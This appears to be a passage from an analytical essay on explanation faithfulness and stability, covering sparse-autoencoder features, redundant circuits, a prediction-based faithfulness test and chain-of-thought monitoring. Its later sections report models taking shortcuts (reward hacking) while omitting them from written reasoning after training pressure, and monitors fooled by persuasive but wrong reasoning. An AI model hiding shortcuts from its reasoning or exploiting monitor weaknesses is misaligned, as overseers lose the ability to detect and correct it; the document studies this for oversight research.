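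The check covers only the changes it tries. In an image with thousands of pixels, random changes may never hit the few pixels that matter, and an attacker would look for those. The check therefore makes a stable default safer but does not protect it against deliberate manipulation.

### A provider's choice of measure

If the right measure depends on the use, a company that explains its own model can choose the use, or the measure, that makes the model look best. In the example with two pools of blood, a vendor who wanted to hide the tool's reliance on the scanner mark could report sufficiency, which favours the explanation that names blood. A lender could choose a reference profile that keeps an embarrassing factor off the list. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ambiguity in explanations lets providers choose explanations that are hard to contest.

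Their remedy is to publish the three choices and the reasons for them so that others can challenge both. This helps only if someone has the access and expertise to do so. A stronger safeguard is for a regulator or an independent auditor to choose the measure before seeing the results. The same applies to the weighted method, since a provider who sets the weights can give stability more weight until an inconvenient dependency disappears from the explanation.

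Requiring one universal measure would also limit this freedom, but a provider could then train the model to score well on that measure, and it would be the wrong measure for some of the people who depend on it.

### Giving both explanations

Another reply to both objections is to give the overseer both a faithful explanation and a stable one, and to report how they differ. Then nobody has to know in advance whether there is a fault, and the provider cannot leave out the fragile dependencies without the overseer noticing.

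It is more useful to report the largest change in the output that the stable explanation fails to predict, within a stated distance of the input, than the difference between the attributions. On the rippled line at x = 0, the two explanations give 11 and 1, but the ripple never moves the output by more than 0.01. The largest unpredicted change there is 0.01 for any distance of 0.0016 or more, and less for shorter distances. In the spike model at x₂ = 0.51, it is about 1.8 for changes of up to 0.1 in x₂. The overseer can compare this number with the margin by which the output cleared or missed the cut-off. An unpredicted change of 0.01 could reverse the result for an applicant who failed by 0.002, but not for one who passed by 0.2.

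The wine experiment offers some evidence that people can handle two versions of an explanation. Participants who saw suppressed attributions could switch to the originals by moving the mouse, and they took no longer than those who saw only ordinary attributions. But about two-thirds of them gave scores closer to the suppressed version than to the original, and the experiment didn't test what happens when the more reassuring version is wrong. A radiologist with two maps might likewise settle on the cleaner one, so the warning about unpredicted changes should be visible without her looking for it.

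## The same conflict in explanations of language models

Overseers of language models can compute attributions for the words in a prompt, but they often rely on other kinds of explanation. A circuit is a part of the network that reproduces a particular behaviour of the whole network. A sparse-autoencoder feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that a second network has learned to detect, and it often matches something a person can name, such as percent signs. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text the model produces before its answer.

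Max-sensitivity compares lists of numbers, so it does not apply directly to a circuit or a paragraph of text. These explanations still require a choice between reporting every dependency and reporting only the persistent ones, because each has to cover a range of prompts. Circuits and features add a further difficulty because two searches of the same model can return different results even when neither has gone wrong.

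### Features that change with the random seed

The encoder in a sparse autoencoder turns the activations at one point in the model into a much longer list of numbers, called features, almost all of which are zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations from that list.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired each feature in one with its best available counterpart in the other. They counted a feature as shared if the encoders and decoders gave the same pairing and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular directions. Only 42% of the roughly 32,000 features were shared, and 30% were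 shared in larger autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B.

The language model was the same in both runs, so we can't infer from these differences whether its behaviour is erratic. Similarly, repeated SHAP runs gave Alice two lists of reasons for one loan decision.

The overlap depends on how researchers train the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose found that it rose with longer training, fell as features were added, and was higher for an older design. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of data and compared each resulting autoencoder with a reference trained on activations from 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). For one design on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet even with 5 million, the rebuilt activations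 preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference's did, so an evaluator who checked only the rebuilt activations would have missed that almost none of the features matched.

Low overlap does not prove that the features are wrong. Suppose one autoencoder describes part of the model's activity with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so by the 0.7 rule they share no features. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues that suggests something like this happens in practice. In that work, features that changed with the seed contributed little to rebuilding the activations or to prediction, and they lay in small groups of directions that did reappear.

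One would also expect a small average contribution from a feature that matters a great deal, but only rarely. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders, about 35% of one autoencoder's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The features that were active least often were typically unmatched, although some unmatched features were active quite often. Many unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in another run responded to something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the model's activity but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

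Features can also fail to carry over between prompts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes a feature linked to refusing requests, which researchers found using chat-formatted text and which did not generalize to ordinary web text. It also reports that steering, which pushes the model's activations along a feature's direction, can work on some inputs and fail or have side effects on others. These comparisons involve fairly different prompts, so they show that a feature's range is limited but not how much the feature varies between near-identical prompts.

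### Several circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation can meet the standards researchers use for circuits. One such standard is circuit error, the share of inputs for which the circuit and the full network give different answers. They used networks small enough to test every possible circuit, trained on simple logical functions. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

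They found many circuits with zero error in this network. Even a single circuit had several consistent accounts of what its units computed. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the steps of each. They tested each match by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network and checking that the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several places in the network.

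Two auditors could therefore report different circuits for the same behaviour, and both circuits would get perfect scores on the usual measures of faithfulness. Whether this matters depends on how the auditors plan to use the explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to support prediction or control. Either circuit is enough to predict the network's answers, but if the auditors disable the circuit they found to remove the behaviour, the other circuit might still produce it.

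XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation of it has very few facts to fit. A language model has far more inputs to constrain an explanation, but also far more parts to build one from. The experiment therefore does not show how many circuits would fit a typical behaviour of a large model.

With a large model, researchers must also choose which prompts the circuit should cover, and this choice has much the same effect as the width of smoothing. A circuit that gives the model's answer for 990 of 1,000 prompts has an error of 0.01, even if one missing component explains all ten failures. If those ten prompts are the dangerous ones, the low average error is misleading. A narrower set of prompts would reveal the component, but that circuit might not apply to other prompts.

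### Whether reproducible findings are faithful

*Rigorous Interpretation* argues that these problems are a reason to demand more consistency. Many interpretations can fit the same observed behaviour, so researchers should look for those that survive repeated runs, small perturbations and new data. If several methods meet this requirement, their results should overlap, and the overlap is more likely to describe what causes the behaviour. According to the paper, sparse autoencoders currently fail the test of reproducibility, but probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations, pass it.

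In one of the paper's examples, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to give the doctor a grammatical gender. It uses the masculine, and researchers find a neuron that causes this. If every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first reading would mean that the model is biased.

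Both readings fit the neuron's activity on any text like the training text, however often researchers repeat the analysis. A sentence about a female doctor can distinguish them, because the neuron should be active if the first reading is correct and inactive if the second is. According to the paper, reproducibility is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and an interpretation must also make correct predictions about unfamiliar cases.

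This addresses the worry that a reproducible interpretation might be wrong, but it does less about the risk that a set of reproducible interpretations is incomplete. Suppose each training run has an independent 20% chance of finding a rare feature. An auditor who trains two autoencoders and keeps only the features that appear in both will keep the rare one 4% of the time. An auditor who trains nine and keeps every feature will have it 87% of the time. If each run finds a common feature 95% of the time, the first auditor will keep it 90% of the time. Requiring a feature to appear in both autoencoders therefore removes rare features far more often than common ones, whether or not they are real.

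Repetition cannot help if every run misses the same thing. For example, a lender's language model might approve any application containing a particular phrase. If that phrase never occurs in the autoencoders' training text, they have no examples from which to learn a feature for it, so their agreement would not be evidence that the model lacks this fault.

The claim that reproducibility is necessary also holds only for confirming a mechanism, not for finding one. If only one run in nine identifies the phrase, the search is not reproducible. But anyone can test the finding by adding the phrase to rejected applications, and if the model then approves them every time, the finding is sound. An auditor looking for rare faults should therefore collect candidates from every run and require reproducibility only of the experiment that tests each one. This takes more work, because many candidates will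 fail their tests.

### Explanations that help predict the next answer

A model that explains its answer in words does not say exactly how that answer would change. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have a second model draw the implications. They count an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Their test has four steps:

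1. Give the model a case, such as a description of a patient who may have heart disease, and record its answer and explanation.
2. Choose another real case from the same dataset that differs in no more than two features, such as age.
3. Ask a predictor model how the first model will answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. Put the new case to the first model and check both predictions.

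The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11% to 37%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Gains by subject ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

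Any sensible explanation might provide some of this help, whoever writes it. To check, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. A model's explanations therefore seem to include some information about its own workings that outsiders lack, but most of the benefit came from information that an outsider could also supply.

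The average also obscures some bad failures. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average score may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

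### How the prediction test rewards stability

The prediction test makes one purpose of stability part of faithfulness, because it judges an explanation of one case by how well it helps a predictor on neighbouring cases. Suppose a predictor without an explanation correctly predicts a model's answers in 80 of 100 neighbouring cases. Of the 20 errors, 15 come from not knowing a general rule that the model follows and 5 from not knowing a quirk. An explanation that states only the rule raises the score to 95, removing 75% of the errors, while one that states only the quirk raises it to 85, removing 25%, even if the quirk determined the model's answer in the original case.

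The test still counts fragile dependencies to some extent. If a model approved an application only because of an odd combination of age and occupation, stating this would help the predictor see that changing either one will reverse the decision. Such a dependency counts in proportion to the number of neighbouring cases it affects, much as it would in an average squared error.

The test also does not measure whether the explanation itself is stable, so the explanations for two nearly identical patients could be quite different and both score well. Its neighbouring cases are also further apart than those in most tests of attributions, since moving a patient into another age band is a much bigger change than adding faint noise to a scan. An explanation can therefore do well on this test and still miss that the model's answer depends on the exact wording of the prompt.

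### Reasoning that a monitor cannot use

An explanation may score low on the prediction test because it does not reflect what the model does, or because the predictor failed to use it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers should test these two possibilities separately. They call a step of written reasoning faithful if it reflects the internal computation behind the output. They call a behaviour monitorable if a particular monitor, reading the reasoning or the answer, detects it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline does.

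Their first study examined how DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model, looked for security flaws in code. The researchers neutralized a direction in its activations associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. They treat this as evidence that the stated reasoning has some connection to the model's computation. A jury of three other language models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, but were right only 42% of the time, less than the 53% they would have scored by calling every analysis correct.

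In one case, the model claimed that null characters hidden in a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its memory. This overflow could not happen, because the functions involved all stop at the same null character. Two human experts rejected the analysis, but the jury accepted it. The jury had enough information to reject it too, but was apparently persuaded by a coherent explanation.

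The second study showed the opposite pattern. When the researchers added to factual questions a false claim that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer, DeepSeek-14B often adopted that answer. In a balanced test of 22 cases, a monitor correctly classified every case by whether the claim had swayed the model. All seven attempts to find a compact part of the network responsible for the behaviour failed, so the researchers could not check whether the model's reasoning described the real cause. The reasoning usually mentioned the expert, but that does not show how the claim affected the answer.

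Neither study fully separates the two properties. In the first, the effect of the neutralized direction was of only borderline statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that the reasoning was faithful. In the second, a rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing. The distinction is still sound, and the jury's failure is good evidence that giving a monitor more information does not guarantee better judgments. Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors, but point out that a better monitor would not make the reasoning more faithful.

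Li and colleagues also note that companies sometimes release a summary of the reasoning instead of the original. A summary may leave out hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, which a monitor could use to judge how confident the model was. Like a smoothed attribution, a summary is easier to read but may omit the variation that signals a problem. They did not test summaries, so it is unknown how much useful information monitors lose in practice.

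### Training that acts on the written reasoning

If explanations are inconsistent or alarming, a developer might be tempted to train the model to write better ones. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows a danger of doing this. In a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the report estimates the effect of training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning. The estimate concerns shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task.

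Google analysed a small existing training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall.

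If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, including 11 the model did not mention, there were 126 at the end, including 46 it did not mention. A monitor that relied on the model's words would have detected a fall from 89 to 80, while the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

Google was studying shortcuts, so the run does not show what would happen if a developer penalized explanations for varying between similar prompts. It does show that training can change an explanation without removing the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. A curvature penalty on an image classifier can make the gradient vary less only by changing how the model responds to its input, because the gradient is a mathematical property of the model. But written reasoning is a separate output, so a model can learn to write something else while continuing to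 act as before.

A penalty for unstable explanations could fail in the same way. A language model might most easily avoid it by giving every loan applicant the same paragraph about income and repayment history, whatever decided the case. Some developers instead build the explanation into the computation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does this by passing predictions through a layer of named concepts, but this approach requires replacing the model. A developer who keeps the model and trains only its explanations should test whether they still help predict the model's answers, using cases and a predictor that were not part of the training.
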